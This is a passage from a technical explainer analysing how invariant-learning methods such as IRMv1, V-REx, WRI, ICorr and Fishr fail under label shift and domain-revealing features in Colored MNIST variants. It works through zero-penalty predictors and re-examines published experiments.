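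The shape predictor incurs a penalty if shape's reliability changes between domains. Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, varied the rate of label noise between two class-balanced Colored MNIST domains while keeping colour's error rates at 20% and 10%. IRMv1's test accuracy was 70.4% when the noise rates differed by 5 percentage points. It was close to 50% when they differed by 10 points, the same gap as colour's, and approached ERM's accuracy as the gap grew further. A change in class balance produces no such penalty, so IRMv1 can still use shape, but the change also allows it to use colour.

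### A colour-only predictor with zero penalty

Let a predictor output $a$ for a positive colour and $b$ for a negative one. In domain A, 82% of examples have a positive colour, and positives with a positive colour make up 81% of all examples. The negative colour covers the other 18%, half of them positives. The corresponding figures for B are 26% and 8% for the positive colour, and 74% and 2% for the negative colour. Zero penalty then requires two equations:

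$$\begin{aligned}\text{A:}\quad & a\,(0.82\,\sigma(a)-0.81)+b\,(0.18\,\sigma(b)-0.09)=0\\ \text{B:}\quad & a\,(0.26\,\sigma(a)-0.08)+b\,(0.74\,\sigma(b)-0.02)=0\end{aligned}$$

Two equations in two unknowns can have isolated solutions. One solution here is $a=b=0$. Solving numerically gives one more, $a\approx0.83$ and $b\approx-2.57$, which correspond to probabilities of 0.70 and 0.07. The table shows how the second solution produces a zero gradient in both domains.

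| | Predicted probability | Actual, A | Part of gradient, A | Actual, B | Part of gradient, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive colour | 0.70 | 0.99 | −0.198 | 0.31 | +0.084 |
| Negative colour | 0.07 | 0.50 | +0.198 | 0.03 | −0.084 |

In A, the prediction for a positive colour is not confident enough and the prediction for a negative colour is too confident. A larger multiplier would improve the first and worsen the second by the same amount. In B, the two errors are swapped. None of the four predictions is close to optimal, but no rescaling would help in either domain.

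The mean risk of this colour predictor over the two domains is 0.45, compared with 0.56 for the shape predictor. Both have zero penalty, so IRMv1's objective is lower for the colour predictor at every value of $\lambda$. In the test domain, colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, so the colour predictor's accuracy is 10%. More training data would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact probabilities.

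With equal class balance, the same equations rule colour out. Let $q_e$ be the probability that colour agrees with the label in domain $e$. If half the examples are positive, the zero-gradient condition becomes

$$a\,\sigma(a)-b\,\sigma(-b)=q_e\,(a-b)$$

The left side is the same in every domain. If two domains have different values of $q_e$, the equation can hold in both only if $a=b$. Substituting $b=a$ gives $a\,(2\sigma(a)-1)=0$, whose left side is positive unless $a=0$. So the only colour-only predictor with zero penalty is the one that outputs zero whatever the colour. The proof requires a class balance of one half, which the standard Colored MNIST domains have.

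Moving the class balances of A and B symmetrically towards 50% raises the risk of the colour-only solution. Its risk equals that of the shape predictor when A is about 59% positive and B about 41%. When the balances are closer than that, the shape predictor has the lower risk.

IRMv1 can also choose predictors that use both bits, which gives it four logits to set and still only two equations. The zero-penalty predictor with the lowest risk in A and B has these logits:

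| | Positive colour | Negative colour |
|---|---|---|
| Positive shape | 2.67 | −1.13 |
| Negative shape | 0.05 | −2.90 |

Its mean risk is 0.356, only slightly above the 0.352 that ERM achieves without a penalty. The sign of its logit follows colour in all four cases, so test accuracy is again 10%. The logit for a negative shape with a positive colour is barely above zero. If it were slightly negative, test accuracy would be 42.5%, still well below the shape rule's 75%. The average test loss is about 1.4, the same as ERM's to one decimal place, compared with 0.56 for the shape rule.

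Other failures of IRM don't need label shift. The extra zero-penalty predictors that Kamath and colleagues found in balanced domains exist only when shape disagrees with the label less than 14.6% of the time with squared loss, or less than about 7.7% with cross-entropy. In Colored MNIST, shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) assumes the same class balance in every domain and proves that, under mild conditions, a predictor can satisfy IRM using only unstable features and have lower training risk than the best invariant predictor. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably produce the intended invariance, and proposes extrapolating the penalty beyond the training domains. In the two-bit task with 25% noise, however, unequal class balance is what allows a predictor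 based on colour alone.

### How far more domains help

Each extra domain adds one equation, but Kamath and colleagues proved that, for balanced two-bit domains, equations after the second add no further constraint. If shape's reliability is fixed, the gradient changes linearly with the colour error rate, so a predictor with zero gradient at two different rates has zero gradient at all of them. In their failing example, IRMv1 selects the same bad predictor however many such domains are added, provided colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. Choe and colleagues trained on 2, 3, 5 and 10 domains, with colour error rates spread between 10% and 30%. Test accuracy was 70.1% with 2 domains and 68.4% with 10.

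When class balance varies too, extra domains can help. For a given predictor, the gradient then has the form

$$g_e=c_0+c_1\pi_e+c_2q_e+c_3\pi_eq_e$$

where the four coefficients depend on the predictor but not on the domain. Suppose a third training domain has balanced classes and a colour that is right 85% of the time. The colour-only predictor above has a gradient of 0.038 there, so the shape predictor's objective is lower once $\lambda$ exceeds about 220. This is a modest weight, since Choe and colleagues used 10,000. But three equations don't determine four logits, so some predictors that use both bits still have zero penalty.

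Four domains can be enough if they combine class balances of 90% and 10% with colour rates of 90% and 80% in all four ways. Zero gradient in every domain then forces all four coefficients to be zero. Solving those equations gives, for each colour separately, logits that are either zero or $\pm\log 3$, with the sign set by shape. The lowest-risk choice uses shape for both colours, which is the desired predictor. The four domains work because class balance and colour rate vary independently. In A and B they vary together, and adding more domains along the same line would help less.

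The result holds for two bits and an exactly zero gradient. An image model has many more ways to combine features, and Arjovsky and colleagues note that each domain removes only about one dimension from the set of acceptable linear predictors. Training with a finite $\lambda$ may also stop at a predictor with a small but nonzero penalty.

Choe and colleagues used a version of IRMv1 with a separate multiplier for each class's output. With two classes, this is not necessarily a stricter test. A network can output half the logit for one class and minus half for the other. Both gradients are then half of $g_e$, so the colour-only predictor also passes this test.

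### Skewed digits: the experiment of Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues trained IRMv1 on a version of Colored MNIST in which the two training domains contained digits in different proportions. They split the 50,000 training images at random into two sets and drew $n$ examples from each with replacement. In the first domain, each draw had probability $p/(1+p)$ of being a digit from 0–4 and $1/(1+p)$ of being a digit from 5–9. The second domain swapped these probabilities. They kept the label noise and colour rates from the original task.

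With $p=1$, both groups of digits are equally common. With $p=0.1$, digits 5–9 make up 90.9% of the first domain and 9.1% of the second. Label noise brings the class proportions closer to even, so the positive label (the one for 5–9) makes up 70.5% of labels in the first domain and 29.5% in the second. Smaller values of $p$ mean more skew, as the sampling formula and the results table in the appendix both show, although the paper's main text describes the shift as growing with $p$. The accuracies below are for $n=50{,}000$. The last column gives the mean risk of the colour-only solution, calculated from the zero-gradient equations for each pair of class balances. The shape predictor's risk is 0.56 throughout.

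| $p$ | Positives in the two domains (%) | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Risk of the colour-only solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 69.8 | 69.6 | none except zero output |
| 0.5 | 58.3 / 41.7 | 75.5 | 58.9 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 60.7 / 39.3 | 78.3 | 44.4 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 63.5 / 36.5 | 82.6 | 27.6 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 70.5 / 29.5 | 84.6 | 17.2 | 0.50 |

Test accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points while training accuracy rose by about 15. Predicting the label from colour alone would give 85% training accuracy, and the network at $p=0.1$ came within half a percentage point of that. Its test accuracy was about the same as ERM's 17.1% on the balanced task.

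More data helped only at moderate skew. At $p=0.4$, test accuracy rose from 40.9% with 25,000 examples per domain to 50.5% with 100,000. At $p=0.1$ it fell slightly, from 19.0% to 16.7%.

These domains differ by covariate shift in shape, not label shift. The label agrees with the digit group 75% of the time in both domains, so exact IRM still allows the shape representation. The failure must therefore come from the relaxation, the optimisation or the choice of $\lambda$.

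Wu and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on an exact decomposition of risk. Take a representation, fit the best predictor on it in a source domain $s$, and use that predictor in a target domain $t$. Then

$$R_t=R_s+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}+\delta}_{\text{label divergence}}+\underbrace{\mu}_{\text{covariate shift}}$$

The KL term is the extra loss from using the source's label probabilities in the target. The $\delta$ term measures how much more uncertain the label is in the target at the same feature values. The last term, $\mu$, which the researchers call representation covariate shift, measures how much average uncertainty changes because some feature values have become more or less common. They argue that IRM controls the label divergence but not $\mu$, and that this is why accuracy falls as the digits become more skewed.

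The decomposition is correct, but it does not explain this experiment. The label is equally uncertain for both groups of digits, because 25% of labels are flipped in each. Making one group more common therefore leaves the average uncertainty unchanged, so $\mu$ is zero for the shape representation at every value of $p$. Both label-divergence terms are also zero. The decomposition thus gives the shape predictor a risk of 0.56 in both training domains and in the test domain, so this predictor would have worked, but the trained network did not use it.

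The zero-gradient equations explain why the network might rely on colour. Colour depends only on the label in these data, so the equations for a colour-only predictor involve only the class balance and the colour rates, and it doesn't matter whether the imbalance came from label shift or from skewed digits. At $p=0.1$ they have a solution with logits of about +2.3 for the positive colour and −0.4 for the negative one, so its predictions follow colour. Its mean risk is 0.50, below the shape predictor's 0.56. At $p=0.5$ the colour-only solution has slightly higher risk than the shape predictor, and both of its logits are positive, so it would predict "positive" for every image. Between $p=0.5$ and $p=0.4$ its risk drops below the shape predictor's and its predictions begin to follow colour. The measured accuracy falls steeply in the same range.

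The match is suggestive but not proof. Test accuracy had already dropped to 63.3% at $p=0.6$, where colour alone offers no advantage over shape, so the networks were probably combining both features. Wu and colleagues also found that the training schedule matters a great deal even on ordinary Colored MNIST, where IRMv1 failed when they applied the penalty from the beginning and succeeded when they first trained for 190 steps without it. A network that has already learned colour could also keep using it because the penalty is too weak. Reporting each domain's gradient at the end of training would help distinguish these explanations. A gradient near zero in both domains would point to the kind of solution calculated here, and a large one would mean the network had not satisfied even the relaxed constraint.

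## Equal risk in all domains: how variance penalties break

V-REx compares domains only by their risk. The shape predictor with logits of $\pm\log 3$ has zero penalty because its risk is 0.562 in both A and B. But these risks are equal only because shape is equally reliable for both classes, and a predictor based on colour can also have equal risks.

### Risk as an average over the two classes

Let $r_1$ be a predictor's average loss on positives and $r_0$ its average loss on negatives. These are its class-conditional risks. If the predictor uses only the stable feature, label shift leaves both unchanged, and the risk in domain $e$ is

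$$R_e=\pi_e r_1+(1-\pi_e)\,r_0=r_0+\pi_e\,(r_1-r_0)$$

The class balance $\pi_e$ is the only part that differs between domains, so the V-REx penalty is proportional to

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_e)=\mathrm{Var}(\pi_e)\,(r_1-r_0)^2$$

This is zero when every domain has the same class balance, even if one class is harder than the other, but when the balances differ it is zero only if both classes are equally hard. *Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis* (2025) describes the method as encouraging equal loss across domains. Under label shift, a predictor that uses only the stable feature can achieve this only if its loss is the same on both classes.

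For A and B, the variance of $\pi$ is 0.16. Suppose shape agrees with the label for 95% of positives but only 75% of negatives. The table compares the shape predictor that has the lowest average risk over A and B to the best one whose risk is the same in both domains.

| | Lowest average risk | Equal risks |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability, positive shape | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Predicted probability, negative shape | 0.06 | 0.05 |
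| Loss on positives, $r_1$ | 0.361 | 0.402 |
| Loss on negatives, $r_0$ | 0.441 | 0.402 |
| Risk in A / B | 0.369 / 0.433 | 0.402 / 0.402 |

The penalty raises the loss on positives, the easier class, by about 11%. The loss on negatives falls by nearly as much, so the average risk rises by only 0.002. This can be a reasonable trade. Krueger and colleagues analyse a model that must guess whether an input is "costly" or "cheap" with no other information, where the two kinds of mistake incur different losses. Equalising the risks gives the guess with the lowest worst-case risk over all possible mixtures of inputs. Similarly, no other shape predictor has a lower worst-case risk over class balances than the equal-risk one. But if the new domain is mostly positive, as A is, its users get a higher loss in exchange for protection they don't need.

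A similar identity holds under covariate shift in the stable feature, with classes replaced by groups of examples that share a value of that feature. If some groups are harder than others, a domain with more examples from the harder groups has a higher risk. The risk decomposition in *GRIT* (2025) also shows that a predictor's risk can change with the frequency of the stable feature, even when the predictor ignores all unstable features.

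Unequal difficulty can also make the penalty select the wrong feature. In a linear example from Krueger and colleagues, a cause $X_1$ produces the target $Y$, which produces an effect $X_2$. If only the noise in $X_2$ differs between domains, equal risk selects $X_1$, as intended. If only the noise in $Y$ differs, the model can equalise risk only by ignoring $X_1$ and predicting entirely from $X_2$. Krueger and colleagues tried subtracting each domain's label variance from its risk as a baseline, but this did not solve the problem.

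### A colour-only predictor with equal risks

In the original two-bit task, the shape predictor has zero penalty, but it has competition. Consider a predictor that outputs a logit of +1.5 for a positive colour and −2.6 for a negative one. Its class-conditional risks are not constant, because colour is less reliable in B:

| | Loss on positives | Loss on negatives | Share of positives | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
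| Domain A | 0.448 | 0.235 | 90% | 0.427 |
| Domain B | 0.695 | 0.398 | 10% | 0.427 |

Both classes are harder in B than in A, but this predictor does better on negatives than on positives, and B is mostly negatives. The change in class balance cancels the effect of the change in colour's reliability, so the two risks are equal to three decimal places.

The exact solutions form a curve, since equal risk is one equation in two unknown logits. The lowest-risk point on the curve has logits of about +1.32 and −2.18 and a risk of 0.422. The shape predictor's risk is 0.562, so the colour predictor has the lower V-REx objective at every value of $\beta$. In the test domain, the colour predictor is right 10% of the time.

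With balanced classes, no such cancellation is possible. Let $a$ and $b$ be the logits for the two colours, and $q_e$ the probability that colour agrees with the label. For cross-entropy loss, the difference in risk is then

$$R_B-R_A=\tfrac12\,(q_A-q_B)\,(a-b)$$

If colour's reliability differs between the domains, the risks are equal only when $a=b$, which means the output does not depend on colour. For the logits +1.5 and −2.6, the risks would differ by 0.205.

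### Where the extrapolation stops

A more general argument covers predictors that use both bits. If a predictor has the same risk in both domains, any weighted sum of the two risks gives that same number, provided the weights add up to 1. The weights may be negative. With balanced classes, weights of −3 on A and 4 on B are useful, because

$$-3\times0.9+4\times0.8=0.5$$

The weighted sum is therefore the risk in an imaginary domain where colour predicts the label correctly half the time. Colour carries no information there, so the best predictor uses only shape. Since the shape predictor also has equal risks in A and B, it is the best of all equal-risk predictors. The "extrapolation" in V-REx's name is this step from domains where colour is 90% and 80% reliable to one where it is 50% reliable.

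Label shift breaks the argument. The same weights now give the imaginary domain a class balance of $-3\times0.9+4\times0.1=-2.3$, which is not a probability. Krueger and colleagues knew that extrapolated domains can contain negative probabilities, and they left the effect on the solutions as an open question. In this example, the risks already become equal at weights of about 0.44 on A and 0.56 on B. This is an ordinary mixture of the training data, in which colour is still right 84% of the time. The best predictor for it has these logits:

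| | Positive colour | Negative colour |
|---|---|---|
| Positive shape | 2.45 | −1.05 |
| Negative shape | 0.26 | −3.25 |

The sign follows colour in all four cases, so test accuracy is 10%. The average training risk is only about 0.002 above ERM's 0.352. This predictor also minimises the larger of the two training risks. An infinitely strong V-REx penalty therefore gives the same result here as group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the highest training-domain risk and does not extrapolate.

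Even a much smaller imbalance hurts test accuracy. If A were 55% positive and B 45%, the best equal-risk predictor would predict "positive" only when both bits were positive. Its training risk would be about 0.48, still below the shape predictor's, but its test accuracy would be 42.5%.

### Which additional domains help

Suppose a third domain C has balanced classes and a colour that is right 85% of the time. The colour-only predictor with logits +1.5 and −2.6 has a risk of 0.444 there, so the shape predictor has the lower objective once $\beta$ exceeds about 6,200. The only colour-only predictor with exactly equal risks in all three domains is the one that always outputs zero. However, some predictors that combine colour with shape also have equal risks in all three domains, and their risk is lower than that of shape alone.

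C is a problem because it lies midway between A and B in both class balance and colour reliability. Any predictor's risk is a quadratic function of position along the line through A and B, so if the risks are equal at three points, they are equal at every point. Adding more domains on that line therefore adds no constraint.

Adding one domain off the line is enough to make the shape predictor the best of those with equal risks. Suppose domain D is 90% positive, like A, and its colour matches the label 80% of the time, as in B. Weighting A by −3, B by 0.5 and D by 3.5 gives an imaginary domain in which each colour occurs equally often with positive and negative labels. All its probabilities are valid, so the argument used for balanced classes applies again to predictors with equal risks in A, B and D. This holds for any predictor that takes the two bits as input, but it assumes that the risks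 are exactly equal and that shape is equally reliable for both classes.

### Krueger and colleagues' imbalance experiments

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues tested V-REx on three altered versions of Colored MNIST. The class-imbalance version follows Wu and colleagues in varying the proportion $p$ of digits 0–4. At $p=0.5$ the two groups of digits are equally common, and at $p=0$ the training domains share no digits. Another version varies which digits appear without changing the class balance, and the last varies the shades of red and green. Krueger and colleagues ran each condition three times, using the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen for IRM, and found that V-REx clearly outperformed IRM in all three versions.

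To check that IRM's poor results were not due to a bad choice of settings, they drew 340 random combinations of network width, learning rate, penalty weight, the time at which the penalty was increased, and training length for each value of $p$. They counted a run as a success if its test accuracy was above 50% and below its training accuracy. The second condition excludes degenerate rules such as "the opposite of colour".

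| Version | $p$ | V-REx successes (%) | IRM successes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Digit imbalance, classes balanced | 0.1 | 23.7 | 0 |
| Colour imbalance | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 |

V-REx beat chance in about 15 of 340 attempts under class imbalance. It did outperform IRM, but someone without test data would have been unlikely to find a setting that worked.

The risk identity explains why success was possible. As in Wu and colleagues' data, the domains differ by covariate shift in shape, so the grouped version of the identity applies. Both groups of digits are equally hard for the shape predictor, so its penalty is zero at every $p$.

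It also explains why success was rare. In the covariate-shift version of the two-bit task, which corresponds to $p=0.1$, a colour-only predictor can have a risk of 0.45 in both domains. The best equal-risk predictor of any kind has a risk of 0.42 and answers "negative" only when both bits are negative, which gives a test accuracy of 42.5%. A fully successful optimisation would therefore end below chance, and a network could exceed 50% only by stopping at a different predictor, such as the shape predictor. The higher success rate with balanced classes fits this explanation, although the two versions also differ in other ways.

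The shape predictor also satisfies IRMv1, so the identity alone does not explain why V-REx did better. The likely reason is that V-REx's penalty moves the model further from ERM. In the same two-bit task, ERM's predictor has risks of 0.28 and 0.42, a large gap, but its IRMv1 gradients are only −0.02 and +0.02. A small adjustment can remove those gradients and leave the model still relying on colour. Removing the gap in risk takes a larger change, which in this case makes the predictor use shape more.

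Some of the runs probably failed for reasons unrelated to imbalance. Krueger and colleagues found that both methods depend heavily on when the penalty is increased. If the increase comes too early, the network has not yet learned any useful features and tends towards a constant output. If it comes too late, the network has begun to memorise its training data, so all the losses approach zero and both penalties shrink with them.

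*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) compares ERM, group DRO and IRM on imbalanced domains, and reports accuracy separately for classes with many, a medium number of and few examples. In one comparison, accuracy on the classes with few examples was 36.8% for ERM, 33.0% for group DRO and 18.2% for IRM. In another, it was 37.5%, 37.4% and 32.9%. Group DRO did not improve on ERM for these classes in either comparison. Group DRO is closer to V-REx than IRM is, since group DRO and V-REx coincide in A and B, but they need not coincide on other data, so this is indirect evidence about V-REx.

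### Weighting by the frequency of the stable feature

Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, address the case where some values of the stable feature are harder than others and their frequencies differ between domains. Their method, WRI, compares weighted risks instead of plain ones. For domains $i$ and $j$, it penalises the squared difference between

$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[p_j(S)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big]\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}_j\big[p_i(S)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

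where $p_i(S)$ is the frequency of the stable feature's value in domain $i$. Each example's weight is the frequency of its stable feature in the other domain, so both expectations give a value $s$ the same total weight, $p_i(s)\,p_j(s)$. If the probability of the label given $S$ is also the same in both domains, any predictor that uses only $S$ has equal weighted risks.

In the two-bit version of the class-imbalance experiment, these weights solve the problem. Positive shapes get a total weight of $0.9\times0.1$ and negative shapes $0.1\times0.9$ in both domains, so the classes are balanced again. Colour is then right 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in the other, so requiring equal weighted risk rules out predicting from colour.

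To test the method, Wong and colleagues changed Colored MNIST so that label noise depended on the digit, and then also gave each domain different proportions of digits. On an idealised version with both changes, the V-REx penalty was 0.0011 for a predictor based on the digit and 0.0004 for one based on colour, so it favoured colour. The WRI penalty was zero for the digit and 0.0008 for colour. The accuracies on images were:

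| Method | Noise varies by digit (%) | Digit proportions also differ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8 | 51.1 |
| IRM | 67.2 | 61.3 |
| V-REx | 67.4 | 58.2 |
| WRI | 75.1 | 74.7 |

Wong and colleagues selected models using validation data from the test domain, so these figures show what each method can achieve with access to such data. WRI also has to estimate the frequencies of a stable feature that it has not yet identified. It alternates between updating the predictor and the frequency estimates, and this process is not guaranteed to converge to the right feature.

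The theory does not cover label shift, which changes the probability of the label given $S$. In the earlier example, where shape agrees with the label for 95% of positives and 75% of negatives, the shape predictor with the lowest average risk has unweighted risks of 0.37 and 0.43 in the two domains. Weighting by the true shape frequencies changes these to 0.16 and 0.34. This correction, designed for covariate shift, widens the gap from 0.06 to 0.17 and so increases the penalty on shape. Under label shift, the weights have to depend on the class instead, as in class reweighting.

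### Comparing covariances instead of risks

Domains can also differ in how noisy their inputs are, for example because snow covers the animals in one set of photographs. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, propose a method for this case, ICorr, which replaces the variance of the risks with the variance of

$$\rho_e=\mathbb{E}_e\big[(f(X)-\mathbb{E}_e f(X))\,Y\big]$$

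The ICorr paper calls $\rho_e$ a correlation, though it is a covariance. Input noise that is independent of the label can raise the risk without changing $\rho_e$. In the paper's two-bit example with different noise in each domain, a very strong V-REx penalty yields a predictor that always outputs zero, with a loss of 0.5, while ICorr yields the shape predictor, with a loss of 0.18. On Colored MNIST with one clean and one very noisy training domain, average accuracy on clean test images was 44.2% for ICorr and 33.0% for V-REx, both below chance.

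The effect of label shift on ICorr depends on which class balances occur. With labels of +1 and −1, let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average outputs for positives and negatives. Then

$$\rho_e=2\,\pi_e(1-\pi_e)\,(m_1-m_0)$$

For a shape predictor, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are constant, and $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.09 in both A and B, so the penalty is zero even if one class is harder. A colour-only predictor has $\rho_A=0.144\,(a-b)$ and $\rho_B=0.108\,(a-b)$, so ICorr penalises it unless it ignores colour. On this task, ICorr therefore avoids the colour-only solution that makes V-REx fail.

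This depends on the symmetry between 90% and 10%. If B had balanced classes, the factor $2\pi(1-\pi)$ would be 0.18 in A and 0.5 in B, and ICorr would penalise any shape predictor that separated the classes. Dividing $\rho_e$ by the label variance, $4\pi_e(1-\pi_e)$, would remove the dependence on class balance. ICorr omits this division, and its supporting theorem assumes that the underlying stable feature has the same distribution in every domain.

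### Whether gradient-variance matching inherits the problem

In *Fishr*, Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022) compute the variance of each network weight's gradient across the examples in a domain, then penalise differences in that variance between domains. They argue that gradient methods are "label-aware" by design because the loss depends on the label, whereas methods that only match features ignore the label. On balanced Colored MNIST, Fishr reached 71.2% test accuracy with the settings chosen for IRM.

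A penalty that uses the labels can still depend on the class balance. If a model's last layer turns features into a predicted probability $\hat y$ and the labels are 0 and 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the bias is $\hat y-y$. As Ramé and colleagues show, the average of its square over a domain is the mean squared error in that domain, so matching that average across domains is V-REx with squared error. The identity therefore applies to this part of the penalty, with class-conditional squared errors in place of $r_1$ and $r_0$.

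The remaining weights add further conditions. If a feature is either 0 or 1, only errors on examples where it is 1 contribute to the average squared gradient for its weight. For a feature that marks positive shapes, this average is 0.056 in A and 0.131 in B under the shape predictor with logits $\pm\log3$. Fishr thus penalises this predictor even though both classes are equally hard and V-REx would not penalise it.

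With a feature that marks positive colours, a colour-only predictor that outputs probabilities of 0.67 and 0.25 for the two colours has exactly the same average squared gradients in A and B. A shape-only predictor can also equalise these averages, but only with less confident probabilities of 0.63 and 0.37. Its average risk is then 0.59, compared with 0.47 for the colour-only predictor. With balanced classes, a colour-only predictor can equalise the averages only by outputting 0.5 for both colours.

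These calculations average the squared gradients, whereas the standard form of Fishr first subtracts the average gradient. Ramé and colleagues treat the two as equivalent because average gradients should be close to zero at the end of training, and they found similar accuracy with both. Under label shift, the averages need not be small. For the shape predictor, the average bias gradient is −0.3 in A and +0.3 in B. When Fishr subtracts these averages, it still penalises the shape predictor, and the only colour-only predictor with zero penalty is one that gives a constant output. The standard form therefore still depends on the class balance, although in this small model it no longer favours colour alone.

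## When colour reveals the domain

Arjovsky and colleagues define exact IRM so that it compares domains only at feature values that occur in both. A representation that encodes the domain has no such values, so it satisfies exact IRM whatever the labels are.

### How much overlap the condition needs

Overlap is the degree to which the same representation values occur in more than one domain. Suppose every image in A has a grey border and every image in B a white one, so border colour has no overlap between them. A model that uses only the border can give a positive label a probability of 0.9 for grey and 0.1 for white. Each prediction is optimal in the only domain where that border occurs. The model is right 90% of the time in training and its risk is 0.325, compared with 0.562 for the shape predictor. In a balanced domain where the border is unrelated to the label, the model is right half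 the time.

The border turns a problem with no exact solution into one with many bad solutions. Any representation that includes the border satisfies the condition, even if it also keeps colour, so exact IRM amounts to fitting each domain separately. If the classes were balanced, the border alone would not help to predict the label, but border and colour together would still satisfy the condition. Label shift makes the problem worse because the domain nearly determines the label.

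Exact IRM accepts the border only if it separates the domains completely. If 1% of the images in B had grey borders, a grey border would mean a positive label 90% of the time in A and 10% of the time in B, which breaks the condition. IRMv1 is much more lenient. Let the border match its domain in a share $d$ of images, regardless of the label. The rule "positive if grey, negative if white" is then right in a share

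$$a=0.9\,d+0.1\,(1-d)$$

of the images in both domains. Logits of $\pm\log\frac{a}{1-a}$ give a zero gradient in both, and the two risks are equal, so V-REx has no penalty either. This predictor has a lower risk than the shape predictor once $a$ exceeds 0.75, which happens when the border identifies the domain more than 81% of the time.

Colour can reveal the domain, as the border can. In balanced Colored MNIST, half the images in each training domain are red, so colour alone does not help identify the domain. In A and B, 82% and 26% of the images have the positive colour, and guessing the domain from colour is right 78% of the time. Most of the difference in colour frequency comes from the class balance, since colour's agreement with the label differs by only ten percentage points between the two domains.

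The limiting case is a class that occurs in only one domain. Kaai and Hossain (2023), in *Domain Generalization for Domain-Linked Classes*, report that models generalise extremely poorly on such classes, because a model cannot separate the class from its domain using the training data. Their method transfers what a model learns from classes that occur in several domains, so it does not help if every class occurs in only one.

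A related difficulty arises in *domain adaptation*, where unlabelled data from the new domain are available during training. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) derives a bound on the error in the new domain, but the bound is uninformative when the two domains share no representation values. The paper gives label shift as a typical case of partial overlap, where the bound can rely on reweighted examples in the shared region. The weights may become large where the domains overlap little, which makes the estimates noisier.

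### CMNIST+: three colours and a 90/10 class balance

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a version of Colored MNIST to test whether IRM fails when colour is informative about both the label and the domain. Their dataset, CMNIST+, keeps the 25% label noise and adds blue as a third colour. The first training domain is 90% positive and the second is 10% positive. A parameter $\rho$ sets how reliably each class has its usual colour. Positives are usually green in the first domain and blue in the second, while negatives are usually red in both. At $\rho=0.9$ the colours are:

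| | Positives (%) | Green / blue / red among positives (%) | Green / blue / red among negatives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 90 | 90 / 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 / 90 |
| Second training domain | 10 | 5 / 90 / 5 | 5 / 5 / 90 |
| Test domain | 50 | 10 / 10 / 80 | 40 / 40 / 20 |

The test domain has the same colours for every $\rho$. Most positives there are red, which was the usual colour of negatives in training.

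With these class balances, the probability of the label given the shape cannot be the same in every domain, although Guo and colleagues say it is. If 75% of positive shapes and 25% of negative shapes had positive labels, no mixture of shapes could produce a domain with more than 75% positives. According to their appendix, they reached 90% by flipping a quarter of the labels first and then assigning images to domains based on the flipped labels. This procedure produces label shift, and the probability of the label given the shape differs between the domains exactly as it does in A and B.

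Shape violates IRM's condition, so exact IRM would exclude it even if no shortcut were available. They mistakenly assume that both shape and the domain satisfy the condition, and argue that a network will use the domain because it is more strongly associated with the label.

To predict what networks would learn, they calculated the accuracy of simple rules. The colour rule outputs "positive" unless the image is red. The domain rule guesses the domain from the colour and outputs that domain's majority class, so it outputs "positive" only for green images.

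| Rule | Training, $\rho=0.7$ (%) | Training, $\rho=0.8$ (%) | Training, $\rho=0.9$ (%) | Test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 77.5 | 85.0 | 92.5 | 20 |
| Domain guessed from colour | 74.8 | 81.5 | 88.3 | 35 |
| Shape | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75 |

Guo and colleagues expected ERM to learn the colour rule and IRM the domain rule. In training, the domain rule becomes more accurate than shape at about $\rho=0.70$. In their experiments, IRM's test accuracy fell steeply once $\rho$ exceeded 0.75, to 58.0% at $\rho=0.8$ and 49.3% at $\rho=0.9$. ERM scored 30.2% and 24.6% at the same values, well below IRM, so the penalty still had some effect. These figures are averages over ten runs of a small convolutional network, with models chosen by validation loss on the training domains only. They also built a series of datasets between Colored MNIST and CMNIST+, and IRM's accuracy declined gradually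 along the series.

Their explanation is that the network encodes the domain and so avoids the comparison between domains. Colour alone does not quite allow this, because at $\rho=0.9$ green images make up 81.5% of the first domain but also 5% of the second. A green image is positive 99.4% of the time in the first domain and 10% in the second, so exact IRM would reject the domain rule.

However, IRMv1 would not rule out a colour-only predictor, because there are three logits to set, one for each colour, and only two gradients to bring to zero. One solution has logits of about 3.24 for green, 0.52 for blue and −2.56 for red. Its mean risk is 0.253, only slightly above the 0.247 of the best colour-only predictor without a penalty and less than half the shape predictor's 0.562, but its test accuracy is 20%. The IRMv1 penalty can therefore fail here as it does in A and B, even though the colours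 do not completely separate the domains.

### Why balancing the classes did not help

As a remedy, Guo and colleagues oversampled the minority class to make the classes equally common within each domain, but IRM's test accuracy did not improve. One reason, by their calculation, is that balancing lowers the domain rule's training accuracy to 50% but leaves the colour rule's at 92.5% for $\rho=0.9$. The colour rule's test accuracy is still 20%.

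Balancing removed the shortcut that their explanation relies on, because when both domains are half positive, the domain alone carries no information about the label. Balancing also makes shape satisfy exact IRM's invariance condition, since a positive shape now means a positive label 75% of the time in both domains. Any remaining failure must therefore have another cause.

In the balanced data at $\rho=0.9$, green images make up 47.5% of the first domain and 5% of the second, so green suggests the first domain. The label is positive for 94.7% of green images in the first domain and 50% in the second. This is a large change, but it affects only 5% of the images in the second domain, so a model that ignores it loses little there. The same is true of blue with the domains swapped.

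A model can also avoid the conflict entirely by treating green and blue as the same colour. The relevant probabilities in the balanced data are:

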